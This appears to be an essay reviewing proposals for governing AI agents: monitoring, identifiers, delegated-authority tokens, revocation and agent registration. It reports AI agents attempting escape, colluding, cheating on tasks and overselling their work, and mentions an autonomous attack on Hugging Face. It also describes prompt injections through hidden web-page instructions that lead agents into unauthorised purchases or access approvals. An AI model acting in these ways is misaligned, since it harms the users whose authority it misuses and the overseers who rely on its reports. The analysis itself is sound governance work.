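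Later work raises doubts about how effective this would be. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, accepts that cloud companies could in principle check customers and keep records when they run models, as others have proposed for training. But a customer who trains a large model is easy to identify and books a long job, whereas a running model receives a huge number of small requests, many from other programs. Nobody has worked out how the checks would work for these requests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a customer whom one provider turns away can split the work among several others. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether misuse would use enough computing power to stand out.

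The doubt about scale seems the most serious. Compute providers might notice a swarm of agents, but one persuasive scammer's agent would look like any other small customer. Providers would not see an agent running on the user's own computer.

The second route relies on banks and other services to turn away agents that lack an identifier from a trusted deployer. This also covers small deployments, unless the agent passes for a human customer. Chan and colleagues worry that such rules would push people towards a few approved deployers, whose agents might, for example, work badly in their language. They suggest concentrating on high-risk services, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens, and on business rather than personal use. Regulators or courts could also consider whether a user adopted the measures when deciding liability.

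*Visibility into AI Agents* recommends more research on whether these measures are feasible and how to reduce their harms, rather than immediate government mandates. It presents voluntary standards as a way to learn where the measures are worthwhile before any become law, but acknowledges that such standards might reveal little about malicious users.

### What governments and the public would see

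In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt, a co-author of *Visibility into AI Agents*, makes the legal case for visibility. A principal who doesn't know what an agent is doing can't correct it, whether the agent is a person or a program. Kolt expects visibility to help people identify problems, intervene and judge whether a rule is working. In some ways AI agents are easier to observe than employees, since developers can make them record their actions automatically and can run experiments on them. Developers can also read an agent's intermediate reasoning, although it may not reflect how the agent reached a decision.

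Kolt describes agents as black boxes in two senses. Researchers have only a rudimentary understanding of how the underlying models work, and people outside the leading companies know little about how those companies design and test them. He thinks identifiers, monitoring and logs can help even while the models remain poorly understood. To address outsiders' lack of knowledge, he also supports giving external auditors more access to the models, including their code and training data.

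He writes that monitoring identifies problems but "does not penalize or prevent them". This is true of logs, but real-time monitoring could hold a suspicious payment before it goes through. He also warns that if AI agents do the monitoring, they can fail in the same ways as the agents they monitor.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the EU's AI Act tacitly assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use. They also argue that the Act's intermittent oversight leaves regulators without suitable tools to monitor agents and intervene.

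In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) want governments to link information about how companies build models into products, how people use those products and what harm results. For example, data showing that many employers screen CVs with the same few systems, combined with reports of discrimination, could point to a common cause. Governments could ask companies how much their products are used in each sector and region, how far those products let models use tools, and how many requests they refuse or accounts they close for misuse. Stein and colleagues also want governments to support identifiers that show people when they are dealing with an agent and which developer is accountable.

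They see two relevant weaknesses. A company that must report misuse has a reason to detect less of it. If people run openly available models on their own hardware, no large company holds the data for a government to request.

The most recent proposal, from Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) in AI Frontiers, is a "model deployment card", a regular report in which an AI company describes how its models behave after release. They propose it because existing model cards rely mainly on tests from before release. The idea came out of an August 2026 workshop with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, standards and regulatory bodies, and industry. The same article proposes registering agents with third parties, but a deployment card would not identify any individual agent.

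One part of the card would cover use by customers:

- misuse, and incidents the company reported to law enforcement
- attempted, successful and refused jailbreaks
- how often models cheat or oversell what they have done
- how reliable and honest they are towards users, and what people use them for

The other part would cover use inside the company. It could include escape attempts by agents, misaligned behaviour such as cheating on tasks, collusion between agents, how long models can run on their own, and how many employees can access the model weights (the files that make up the trained model). This is probably the more valuable half, because outsiders have few other ways to learn about a company's internal agents. The article cites the recent attack that OpenAI's agents carried out autonomously on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

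Hadfield and colleagues suggest publishing the cards after each financial quarter, with some figures public and others restricted to auditors or regulators. They think the burden would be modest, because developers already have most of the data. One company could start voluntarily and create an expectation that others follow, and legislation might eventually require the cards.

The incentive problem that Stein and colleagues describe would fully apply. A company that searched hard for escape attempts would report more of them than a careless rival, and readers might conclude that its models were more dangerous. Auditors would need to know how each company searches as well as what it finds.

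## Credentials that record who authorised an agent

Logs show what an agent did, and an ID shows which agent did it. But an airline selling a ticket to an agent more immediately needs to know whether the customer agreed to the purchase. Some researchers consider this the most important question, and think that common web login technology, with modest additions, can provide the answer.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a service should be able to verify that its visitor is an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user gave it permission for what it is trying to do. For bookings, the paper favours having the booking service store the user's credit card and enforce the spending limit itself. If the user instead pastes the card number into the agent's instructions and tells it to stick to a budget,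 only the agent's compliance protects the money.

### Linking an agent to a legal person

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues define identity binding as authenticating an identity, for example by checking a passport, and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions.

Banks and many other services already carry out the first step, but the second is less familiar. One option is to attach the name to the agent's actions, for example by tagging its internet phone calls with its controller's identity. However, people can strip out such tags, and most calls don't justify revealing a name. Chan, Wei and colleagues therefore suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name. If something went wrong, the other party could ask the intermediary to reveal the name or use it appropriately, much as the police ask internet providers for a subscriber's details.

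It is still unclear who may ask the intermediary for a person's name, and on what grounds. An intermediary that reveals names too readily offers little privacy, but one that always demands a court order won't help a shop with a small unpaid bill. It is also unclear which actions to link to a person. Linking every mouse click is probably infeasible, so the researchers ask whether it would be better to link groups of actions.

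Online platforms have reason to want identity binding because it could help them counter Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many. One man, for example, defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating many fake accounts to stream it. Identity binding could also provide evidence that an agent entered a contract on behalf of a particular principal.

### Proving that a person exists without naming them

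A platform can limit Sybil attacks without anyone keeping a record that links names to accounts. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential which proves that its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. It relies on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or break modern cryptography. A state could, for example, offer one to everyone with a tax number. The holder would prove to a website that the credential is valid by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything more.

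Such a system has to meet two requirements:

- Each issuer gives a person at most one credential and checks periodically that the original holder still has it.
- The holder has a separate pseudonym at each service. Neither the services nor the issuer can connect these pseudonyms, even if they pool their records.

A forum could then give each person one account and permanently ban an abuser without learning their name. Adler and colleagues prefer to have several issuers, so that no single institution controls access. This weakens the limit slightly, because a determined person could open at most five accounts, instead of one, on a forum that accepted credentials from five issuers.

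For agents, the credential addresses cases where an agent discloses that it is an agent but claims to act for a user who doesn't exist. Adler and colleagues imagine a marketplace where AI assistants post listings and negotiate sales. The assistants can prove that they act for a real person, and a person who ignores harm caused by an assistant temporarily loses the ability to vouch for other assistants there. The marketplace could also detect one seller using ten agents to fake demand for an item. Adler and colleagues expect a voluntary scheme to work because trustworthy users would want to vouch for their agents, which would make agents without credentials look suspicious.

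The paper acknowledges that the credential has limits. A victim can't sue a pseudonym, so anyone seeking compensation still needs identity binding. A person can also verify an account and quietly hand it to an agent, and the service may have little evidence of this except signs such as activity at all hours. If a service lets people use one credential without limit, the paper predicts "authentication farms", where people verify accounts for bots.

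A personhood credential also doesn't record what the person allowed the agent to do. The airline in the opening example would learn that a person exists, but not whether that person agreed to buy a ticket.

### How OAuth and OpenID Connect work

OAuth is a standard that lets one service use a person's account at another without learning the password. Suppose a calendar website wants to show a user's flights. It sends the user to the airline's login page, where the user signs in and agrees that the calendar may read the bookings. The airline's authorisation server, the software that handles such approvals, then gives the calendar an access token, a string of characters that the calendar presents whenever it asks for the bookings. The airline can restrict the token to reading bookings and make it expire, and the token works even when the user is offline.

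OpenID Connect extends OAuth to identify the user. An OpenID provider, such as Google, checks the user's login and issues a signed ID token with information about the user. A shop that trusts Google can rely on this token instead of running its own login system.

An agent can take the calendar's place in this arrangement. In practice, though, agents often act through the user's own login. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls this impersonation and contrasts it with delegation, where the token names the user and the agent separately. According to *AI Identity*, an agent can obtain such a token by presenting its own credential and the user's original token to the authorisation server.

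### The tokens for the user, the agent and the delegation

In the scheme by South and colleagues, the user logs in to an OpenID provider and registers the agent there. A company such as OpenAI could do this automatically whenever a customer creates an assistant. Three tokens then describe the relationship:

- The user's ID token is the same as in everyday logins.
- The Agent-ID token identifies the agent. It can hold a bare identifier or a fuller agent ID.
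- The delegation token authorises the agent to act for the user, who signs it. It contains a fingerprint of each of the other two tokens, the limits on what the agent may do, and an expiry time or an address where services can check whether the user has withdrawn permission. It can also summarise the agent's goal.

The fingerprints tie the permission to one user and one agent. If a thief attached the delegation token to a different agent, the fingerprint of that agent's token wouldn't match.

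Two agents can use the same tokens to check each other. South and colleagues give the example of a hospital's agent submitting a claim to an insurer's agent. Without this check, a fraudster's agent could pose as the hospital. If the two agents use different OpenID providers, the providers have to cooperate to confirm the tokens.

Under this scheme, users may have to sign in separately for each service, and the OpenID provider can see which services an agent visits. South and colleagues discuss an alternative, verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that an agent can present directly, in whole or in part, without relying on one central provider. But they expect a mixture of the two approaches to be most practical, because OAuth and OpenID Connect have well-tested software for renewing and cancelling permission.

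### Turning instructions into limits

People instruct agents in ordinary language, such as "book me a flight and a hotel in Lisbon, nothing expensive". South and colleagues don't trust a language model alone to enforce an instruction like this, because the meaning of a phrase such as "sensitive data" varies with context and an attacker may get the model to ignore the limit.

They prefer structured permissions, which are rules precise enough for conventional software to enforce. Such permissions work better for resources (the files, accounts and services an agent may use), which can be listed, than for tasks, which are often open-ended. In their example, a user allows an agent to work on folders about "projectAlpha" but not on financial folders. A language model turns this instruction into a list of permitted and forbidden folders, the user corrects the list, and the system enforces it. If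 an attacker later deceives the agent, it still cannot open the financial folders.

The translation is the weak point because the user may overlook an error in it, especially if the list is long. South and colleagues leave it to future work to test how reliably models translate.

An agent may also need to pass part of its permission to a sub-agent. The accepted principle is scope attenuation, where each step may narrow the authority but never widen it. South describes two ways to do this. With token exchange, the agent asks the authorisation server for a narrower token for its sub-agent, which is slower but keeps control in one place. With token formats such as macaroons, the agent adds restrictions to its own token without contacting anyone.

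*AIP* (2026) favours letting the holder narrow the token because, under OAuth, only the server can do so and organisations can't check each other's tokens without prior arrangements. It also claims that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain. *AI Identity* describes exchanged tokens that name both the user and the agent, but agrees that no widely deployed format carries a verifiable record of the whole chain. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) objects more broadly that proposals to extend OAuth focus on issuing and checking credentials and neglect what happens when agents delegate to other agents.

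### An example with 300 euros

Suppose that at 09:00 on Monday a traveller allows an agent to spend 300 euros on a trip to Lisbon within 24 hours. The agent books the hotel and starts a sub-agent to buy the flight, with 120 euros to spend by 18:00. This example combines the tokens that South and colleagues propose with a narrower token from the authorisation server.

| Token | Issuer | Contents |
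|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | OpenID provider | The traveller's account and the time of login |
| Agent-ID tokens, one each | OpenID provider | The identifiers of the agent and the sub-agent |
| Delegation token | Traveller | The agent may buy flights and hotel rooms for up to 300 euros in total until 09:00 on Tuesday; fingerprints of the traveller's and the agent's tokens; where to check for cancellation |
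| Sub-agent's token | Authorisation server, at the agent's request | The sub-agent may buy one flight for up to 120 euros until 18:00 on Monday; it acts for the agent, on the traveller's authority |

At 14:00, the sub-agent tries to buy a ticket for 110 euros. The airline checks that:

1. An OpenID provider it trusts issued the ID tokens for the traveller and both agents.
2. The traveller signed the delegation token, and the fingerprints match.
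3. The sub-agent's token grants no more than the delegation token. Its limit of 120 euros is below 300, it covers only flights, and it expires 15 hours earlier.
4. The sub-agent can prove that the token is its own, for example with a secret key, so a stolen copy won't work.
5. The purchase fits the token. It is a flight, it costs 10 euros less than the limit, and four hours remain.
6. Neither the traveller nor the agent has cancelled the permission.

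The airline then sells the ticket and records all the parties.

These checks cover only one purchase. Suppose the agent books a hotel for 250 euros at the same moment as the flight. The hotel sees a limit of 300 euros and accepts, so the traveller pays more than 300 euros in total, even though each seller followed the rules. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) prevents this by reserving part of the limit before it issues a single-use credential. If the server reserves 120 euros for the flight, only 180 remain, and the hotel booking fails.

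Existing OAuth extensions cover some of what the example needs. According to *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026), they can restrict a token to one service, represent a delegation and carry structured permission details. But the sub-agent would bypass these controls entirely if it filled in the airline's ordinary checkout page as though it were the traveller, as South notes of agents that operate a browser in this way.

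### Withdrawing permission

If the traveller changes her mind at 13:00, she can cancel the delegation token, and the airline will find out when it checks an hour later. The sub-agent's token has to stop working too. Otherwise, as *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes, a user can cancel the main agent while its sub-agents carry on with their own tokens.

Cancellation is easiest when every service checks each token with a central server before accepting it. If agents narrow their tokens without contacting a server, the traveller may be unable to cancel the copies further down the chain. South calls revocation "largely unsolved" in such systems. Services could send one another security alerts almost immediately, and a token could permit only a fixed number of actions. In the example, a token that works once limits any loss from the sub-agent to 120 euros, however late the cancellation arrives.

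If two users have authorised the same sub-agent, one user's cancellation shouldn't end the other's service. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which such an agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent line of authorisation remains valid.

### When every credential is valid and the ticket is wrong

The traveller wants to fly on Friday. While comparing prices, the sub-agent reads a malicious page with hidden instructions to buy a non-refundable 110-euro ticket for Sunday. The airline runs the same six checks, and the purchase passes all of them.

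*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker manipulates an agent with real authority into using it for the attacker's purposes. For example, an attacker may initiate a purchase that the agent makes with a traveller's authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats prompt injection as much as a problem of authority as one of malicious text.

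The credentials probably make it harder for the traveller to get her money back. South and colleagues explain that, under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for what an agent does if a reasonable outsider would think the agent had permission. The airline doesn't have to rely on appearances, since it has a signed record that the traveller allowed the purchase of a flight for up to 120 euros. South and colleagues see this as an advantage because it reduces disputes over whether an agent had authority.

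Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, distinguish whether a purchase follows the rules from whether it is what the user wanted, two questions that the word "verified" tends to blur. Anyone can check the first afterwards and get a definite answer. There is no such test for the second, because nobody can observe the user's intention directly, and later feedback shows only what the user was willing to tolerate. They criticise the name of Verifiable Intent, a standard that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026. They consider its engineering sound, since it binds the amount, the merchant and the time window. But it carries the user's open-ended instructions without enforcing them, although the name suggests that it does enforce them.

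### Proposed remedies

The most direct remedy is to include the traveller's wishes in the permission. If the token specified Lisbon on Friday, the airline would reject a ticket for Sunday. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system in which the user's side declares the task, the permitted resources and actions, and any prohibited ones before work starts. The declaration can only narrow the agent's authority, and the agent can't change how strictly the system enforces it.

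Experiments in *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) suggest that the service should enforce limits on an agent's access. Notes planted in web pages got browser agents to approve access that their tasks never mentioned. Even when the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was told that only the user's task could authorise such access, 7 of 10 attacks succeeded. When the service applied the same rule, none of 70 attacks succeeded, although the agent sent the request every time. Legitimate requests still went through. The setting was artificial, and stronger models might resist more often, but the service's check doesn't depend on the model.

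Such a check only works for preferences that someone has written down. An attacker who can't change the day could still choose a flight at five in the morning or a fare without luggage. Few travellers would list every preference, and doing so might be as much work as booking the flight.

Another remedy is to ask the user before the agent commits. Google's payment protocol AP2 uses two signed records, one for the user's general instruction and one for the specific basket of goods. The traveller would see "Sunday" and could refuse. But the protocol also lets the agent produce the second record itself if the purchase meets conditions the user set in advance, so the agent can again miss wishes the user didn't write down. Asking every time is also impractical when an agent acts very often. South describes an agent that manages an advertising budget and makes hundreds of changes within seconds.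 People who receive that many requests start approving them without reading.

Bhatia and Neuman suggest that systems report two results, a pass or fail on the rules and a score that estimates, with its uncertainty stated, how well the action matches what the user wanted. The harder an action is to undo, the higher the required score should be. An agent could buy a refundable ticket on a moderate score, but would need a high score or the traveller's approval to buy a non-refundable one. They admit that nobody knows how to set the required score properly, since there is no reliable record of people's intentions to test it against.

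The estimate also loses its value when it passes between companies, because the airline would receive a number without the conversation behind it. The airline could trust the number blindly, try to recalculate it without the traveller's original instructions, or ask for the conversation and intrude on her privacy. Bhatia and Neuman conjecture that there may be no good solution.

Stopping the agent isn't always the best outcome for the user. Bhatia and Neuman give the example of an agent that pays a deposit to hold a flat, after which the letting agency's agent demands the applicant's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor correctly halts the process, but the applicant loses the deposit. A person might have negotiated, or handed over the documents to save the deposit. Bhatia and Neuman want the system to give the user that choice before it stops.

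They also want each token that can cost the user money to include instructions for undoing the action, such as cancelling a pending charge. Those instructions would travel with the permission from one company to the next. This would help with a refundable ticket but not with the Sunday ticket. They propose that every reversal permanently count against the agent that caused it, because easy reversals might tempt developers to let agents guess more often. They haven't measured whether developers would do this. They also don't know who would be legally responsible for carrying out the reversal if one company's agent caused the failure and another company's agent issued the token, or who should decide on a reversal when the user is asleep.

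## Mandatory registration of agents

The airline in the Lisbon example can check the traveller's credentials only because her agent carries them. No law requires the agent to carry them or the airline to ask for them. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics now at Johns Hopkins University, argues that the state should require both. People would have to register an agent before it could buy, sell or sign contracts, and anyone dealing with an agent would have to check its registration.

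Hadfield made the case for mandatory registration in Fortune in October 2024 and developed it in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026), a paper for PNAS that she posted in February. Her August 2026 article with Hendrycks and Wu in AI Frontiers contains a much softer version.

The idea grew out of an earlier proposal to register models. In July 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for developers to list their most advanced models in a national registry. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using unregistered models. The aim was to let the government see what companies were building, so the disclosures would be confidential. The record of agents would instead be public, because people who trade with an agent need it in case they have to sue.

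The argument for registering agents has four steps:

1. People trade with strangers because they can find the other party and take it to court.
2. The state registers companies, vehicles and workers to make this possible.
3. AI agents are starting to act as parties to transactions.
4. Agents therefore need registration too.

### Finding and suing the other party

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) says that legal identity emerged with trade and cities, once people no longer dealt only with locals they knew. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract. Today, a firm has to register with an American state to sue or be sued in its courts, and Hadfield and Koh think both sides need to know they can sue each other before they will sign a contract.

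They also note that private institutions did much of this work in medieval Europe, before the regulatory state existed. Merchants kept records of past behaviour and formed clubs that could exclude cheats. Even now, someone who buys a faulty 20-dollar kettle rarely sues, and instead asks the marketplace or the card company for a refund. But those companies can afford refunds partly because they know who the seller is and can pursue it. So the premise holds in a weaker form, that somebody in the chain has to be able to find the seller. That need not be the buyer, and the information need not come from a public register of agents.

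### Companies, vehicles and workers

Company registration best fits the argument for registering agents. A company files a unique name, an address and the name of someone who can receive legal papers, so a creditor doesn't have to track down the shareholders.

The other two comparisons are looser. A worker's social security number lets an employer check that the worker may take the job, which has little to do with lawsuits. Hadfield cites vehicle identification numbers, along with the registration of medical devices and pesticides, as examples of product registration, which mainly serves regulatory oversight. Still, the car may be a better model for today's agents than the company, because a car cannot be sued and its registration is useful for finding the owner.

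Hadfield's historical examples also have less to do with courts than her argument suggests. The Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE to collect taxes and conscript soldiers. Medieval guilds registered their members to keep everyone else out of the trade, and shared the proceeds with the ruler. A register of agents could come to serve similar purposes. Hadfield would welcome some of them, since she wants it to be a base for later rules, but established companies might welcome it as a way to keep out competitors.

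### Whether agents act as parties

Hadfield takes her example of a future agent from Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. Such an agent would have to sign supply contracts, set prices, arrange insurance and perhaps hire people. In the February 2026 paper, she acknowledges that it is still uncertain whether agents will become this capable. In mid-2025, agents needed the user to enter a name and card details for every purchase.

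By January 2026, PayPal, Google and Amazon had launched protocols that let agents buy things for users, according to Tech Policy Press. In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in an experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe. Claude found products that the staff wanted and adjusted its stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to anyone who asked, and lost money within a month.

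AI agents act in markets without being legal parties. When Claude did a shopkeeper's work, for example, its suppliers would have looked to Anthropic for payment. In October 2026, Aaron Rieke, a former official of the US Federal Trade Commission, told companies at a panel in Washington, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company" (Keith 2026, *Panel*).

Hadfield calls it naïve to answer that the victim can simply sue whoever started the agent. That person is hard to find months later if no rule required the agent to disclose a name. Even if an investigator could trace every action, doing so would be expensive, and people seldom enforce rules that are expensive to enforce. Blame is also hard to establish, because courts mostly hold people responsible for what they could have foreseen, and a user who typed "make a million dollars" may not have foreseen that the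 agent would later commit fraud.

Registration would identify the person behind an agent, but it would not settle who is liable for harm the agent causes. Hadfield acknowledges this and wants legislators to decide liability separately. California has begun to do so. Since January 2026, its law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* (Srinivasan, 2026). But a victim who sues for negligence would still have to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable precautions.

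### From companies to software that can be copied

The law article *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes AIs as having no bodies and being able to copy, split, merge and swarm at will. Even a "single" agent is often several instances running on different models. A company is more stable because forming or dissolving it takes a formal filing.

Hadfield herself raised this problem in 2024, when she wrote that someone would have to decide what counts as a distinct instance. She called the task "eminently doable" and argued that law is good at drawing artificial boundaries. For example, it requires companies to choose a name nobody else has registered and to dissolve formally before they can cease to exist.

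Registration can work for some purposes even when an agent acts in many places at once. A company does the same through its employees, and its creditors can still deal with it. Suppose a firm registers a sales agent and runs 500 copies. If one registration covers them all, a cheated customer can't tell from the register which copy was responsible, but knows whom to sue, which is what Hadfield's argument requires. If each copy needs its own registration, the firm has to file 500, some for copies that exist for a few seconds. Hadfield doesn't say which she means. The February 2026 paper doesn't discuss copying, and the August article calls for a protocol that can trace an agent's genealogy whether it lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years, but doesn't explain how.

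The boundary matters much more if the law treats agents as legal persons, which Hadfield considers possible. A legal person can own property, so if an agent with 50,000 dollars in its own name copies itself, someone has to decide which copy owns the money and which owes the debts.

Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that for two thousand years non-human legal persons, such as Roman associations, Hindu idols and rivers, have worked through human officeholders whom the law can locate, question, prosecute and replace. Companies have such officeholders, but an AI agent may not. Requiring a named, accountable human for every agent would supply one, and this is probably the part of Hadfield's proposal that the company analogy supports best.

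Registering a named human for each agent may still not be enough when agents delegate work to one another. Srinivasan describes one company's agent passing work to a second company's agent, which passes work to a third's. No person chose the combination, and whoever deployed the first agent may not know the others took part. If all three were registered, a victim would know whom to contact about each agent, but proving who caused the loss would require records of what passed between them.

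Some agents might have no owner. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, compares agents to canines. Someone bitten by a Pomeranian can sue its owner, but a wolf has no owner to sue or to register it. Compulsory registration could affect an ownerless agent only indirectly, if everyone refused to trade with it.

### What the three versions would require

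| | October 2024 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to register | Agents need a registration and an ID; the law might also require a responsible person or business, named in every transaction | Agents need a public, lasting and traceable identity, tied to an accountable person or business if the law makes users or developers strictly liable | Agents that want an identifier register with a third party that knows their principal |
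| Duty to check | Anyone dealing with an agent | Counterparties, as one way to enforce registration | None; each counterparty decides how much to check |
| Agents covered | Those that take part autonomously in online transactions | Those that operate with a high degree of autonomy in markets | Depends on the context, with stricter requirements for acts such as opening bank accounts or renting AI chips |
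| Keeper of the register | Not stated, though the comparisons are with state registers | A public regime created by law | Third-party registries, with no new government body |
| Unregistered agents | Not stated; businesses would presumably turn them away | Not stated; an agent whose registration is revoked loses its business | Counterparties may deal with them anyway |

The August 2026 version is hardly mandatory, since it would need no new legislation and could start with companies adopting existing standards. But the article does say that an ID system could require agents to show ID for certain activities. Because the article reports a design by workshop participants, it may reflect a compromise more than a change in Hadfield's own view.

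The move from a public register to private ones conflicts with Hadfield's argument six months earlier that private schemes can manage relations only among their members and the parties to a transaction. A photographer whose pictures an agent copies, for example, has no contract with the agent or its registry. The August design would let the photographer ask the registry to trace the agent, but without legislation it is unclear why a private registry would do so before a court ordered it to.

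The 2024 proposal would have disclosed the responsible person's name in every transaction, but the August 2026 proposal keeps it behind a pseudonymous identifier until someone needs it. In 2024, Hadfield also thought separate legal status for agents was "probably something we'd have to do" in a world with more agents than people. Hadfield and colleagues now doubt that it is necessary, and worry that owners could use it to shift their liability to an agent.

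None of the versions sets a penalty for failing to check an agent's registration. The 2023 proposal for models put the duty to check on commercial buyers only, but the 2024 rule for agents covers "anyone", which would include a consumer who doesn't know that an agent runs the shop they are buying from. The texts also don't settle which country's register counts when an agent trades across borders.

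### Registration as a condition of trade

The proposals for instance IDs mostly deal with what happens after something goes wrong, whereas Hadfield's register would be useful even in ordinary transactions. Suppose an agent orders 2,000 kettles from a factory for $30,000, payable in 30 days. If the factory can't find out who would owe the money, it will sensibly demand payment in advance or refuse the order. If it can look up the business behind the agent, it can check that business's credit and ship the kettles. The register also helps the business behind the agent, because it establishes who is entitled to sue the factory if the kettles arrive broken.

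Registration would also provide a basis for later rules. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents working in law, finance or critical infrastructure may need an equivalent of the licences human professionals hold. An agent that broke the rules would lose its registration, and everyone required to check registration would stop dealing with it. Hadfield calls this a form of "off-switch", an idea she had already proposed as a governance solution in *Building an Off Switch for AI* (Hadfield, 2023).

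The off-switch works only if counterparties check the register every time they deal with an agent, not just the first time. It must also apply to the owner, who could otherwise copy the software and register it under a new name. Hadfield and Koh leave open how long a bad record should last, for example whether an agent that accidentally broke a contract should be blacklisted permanently.

Like IDs, registration numbers can be spoofed. According to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*, Estonia's government has drafted a bill for a central database of agent codes, but Arne Ansper of the IT company Cybernetica objects that registration achieves nothing unless agents also get a strong means of authentication. Registration also doesn't ensure that the factory gets its 30,000 dollars. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* includes available funds among the preconditions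 for the law to work when transactions involve money or significant risk.

### Burden and innovation

The main objection is that compulsory registration would cost too much and slow the technology down. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, arguing that it could hinder American technological development, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. *AI Regulation*, a 2024 law review article that Hadfield cites on the burden of disclosure, makes the objection in more detail. Registrants usually have to file documents and report changes, and often pay fees. Small developers may find compliance harder than large ones do, and manual paperwork for each release would delay updates, including fixes.

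These burdens look heavier for agents than for most things that governments register. A company can spread the cost of a filing over many years, but a sub-agent may finish its work before anyone could review its registration. Mark Zuckerberg expects hundreds of millions of agents, if not billions. Nobody would check that many entries by hand, and registers that nobody checks become inaccurate. *AI Regulation* cites a US government audit that concluded the accuracy of about 500,000 food labels would depend largely on the food industry.

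Hadfield replies that the burden has to be weighed against the benefits and that registration can be light. Under her scheme for models, a developer would only have to disclose information, not pass any test. Counterparties would do most of the enforcement, which reduces the state's workload and gives developers a commercial reason to register. She also denies that having no rules favours innovation. Companies already register to do business, and she expects a flood of agents without comparable rules to cause chaos in the markets they are supposed to serve.

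The point about light paperwork is weaker for agents than for models, because only a few models would be advanced enough to need registering. Hadfield and colleagues give a better reply in the August article, where they observe that people need ID to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Requirements that rise with the stakes would remove most of the burden, since most of what agents do is trivial. This gives up much of the 2024 proposal, under which anyone dealing with an agent would have to check whether it is registered. Registration would also achieve less, because the agent spamming film forums in the opening case probably wouldn't need to register, though the one ordering 2,000 kettles on credit might well.

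## Registration in exchange for legal benefits

Several proposals from 2026 would keep registration voluntary but attach legal benefits to it, as company law does with incorporation. A baker doesn't have to incorporate, but one who does gets limited liability, so if the business fails, its creditors can take the ovens but not the baker's house. In return, the baker puts a name and address on a public record. A legislature could offer a similar bargain to people who run AI agents.

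### Werbach's three tiers

Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, proposes giving AI agents legal benefits in exchange for registration in "Agents, Inc", an article from March 2026. He draws on systems that already let outsiders recognise the parties in complicated markets, such as company registers, identifiers for securities and business numbers. He treats registering an agent as a "constitutive" act, meaning that it creates something new in law, much as a company doesn't exist until the state accepts its filing. A car, by contrast, exists whether or not anyone registers it.

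His scheme has three tiers:

- Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier, so that a complaint or a court order can refer to it.
- Standard registration records defined attributes of the agent and makes it what Werbach calls a "legal-governance object". It also brings legal protections, which are the reason to volunteer.
- Full registration requires a surety bond and a Ricardian contract for resolving disputes.

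Werbach borrows limited liability from company law as the incentive to register. He also borrows the safeguard against its abuse, piercing the veil, in which a court disregards the company and holds its owners liable.

A surety bond is a promise by a third party, the surety, to pay up to a fixed sum if someone fails to meet an obligation. Building contractors often need one so that the client gets some money if the contractor abandons the job. The surety then claims the money back from the contractor, so a bond is closer to a loan guarantee than to insurance. Werbach proposes that registrants post the bond through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically.

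A smart contract can release money, but it can't judge whether an agent broke a promise. The Ricardian contract partly addresses that problem by stating an agreement in a single document, both in words a court can interpret and in a form software can process. Ian Grigg devised it while working on a bond-trading system called Ricardo, according to *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents*. An agent's contract might, for example, name an arbitrator, and the smart contract would pay the bond it held to whomever the arbitrator chose.

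Werbach also wants the register to run on a blockchain, without a central keeper. The American Arbitration Association's *Identity, Trust and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* explains that a signature proves only that a particular key signed a transaction, not which person or company holds the key. Someone would still have to check registrants' identities before a victim could use the register to find anyone.

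A private register could not stop a court from taking the owner's house. Werbach says his scheme would not depend on government mandates, and registration would indeed be voluntary. But the legal protections have to come from the law, so a legislature would probably have to act before the standard tier had much to offer.

### Why insurers might sustain the scheme

Werbach expects the register to supply the information that an insurance market needs, and the register and the market to reinforce each other. An insurer has to know what it is covering and how often similar things have gone wrong. For example, if one agent in 100 caused a $50,000 loss each year, the insurer would have to charge each user $500 a year just to cover the claims. If the rate were one in 10,000, $5 would be enough. An insurer without loss records tied to particular agents can't tell which price is right, and may refuse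 to sell any cover.

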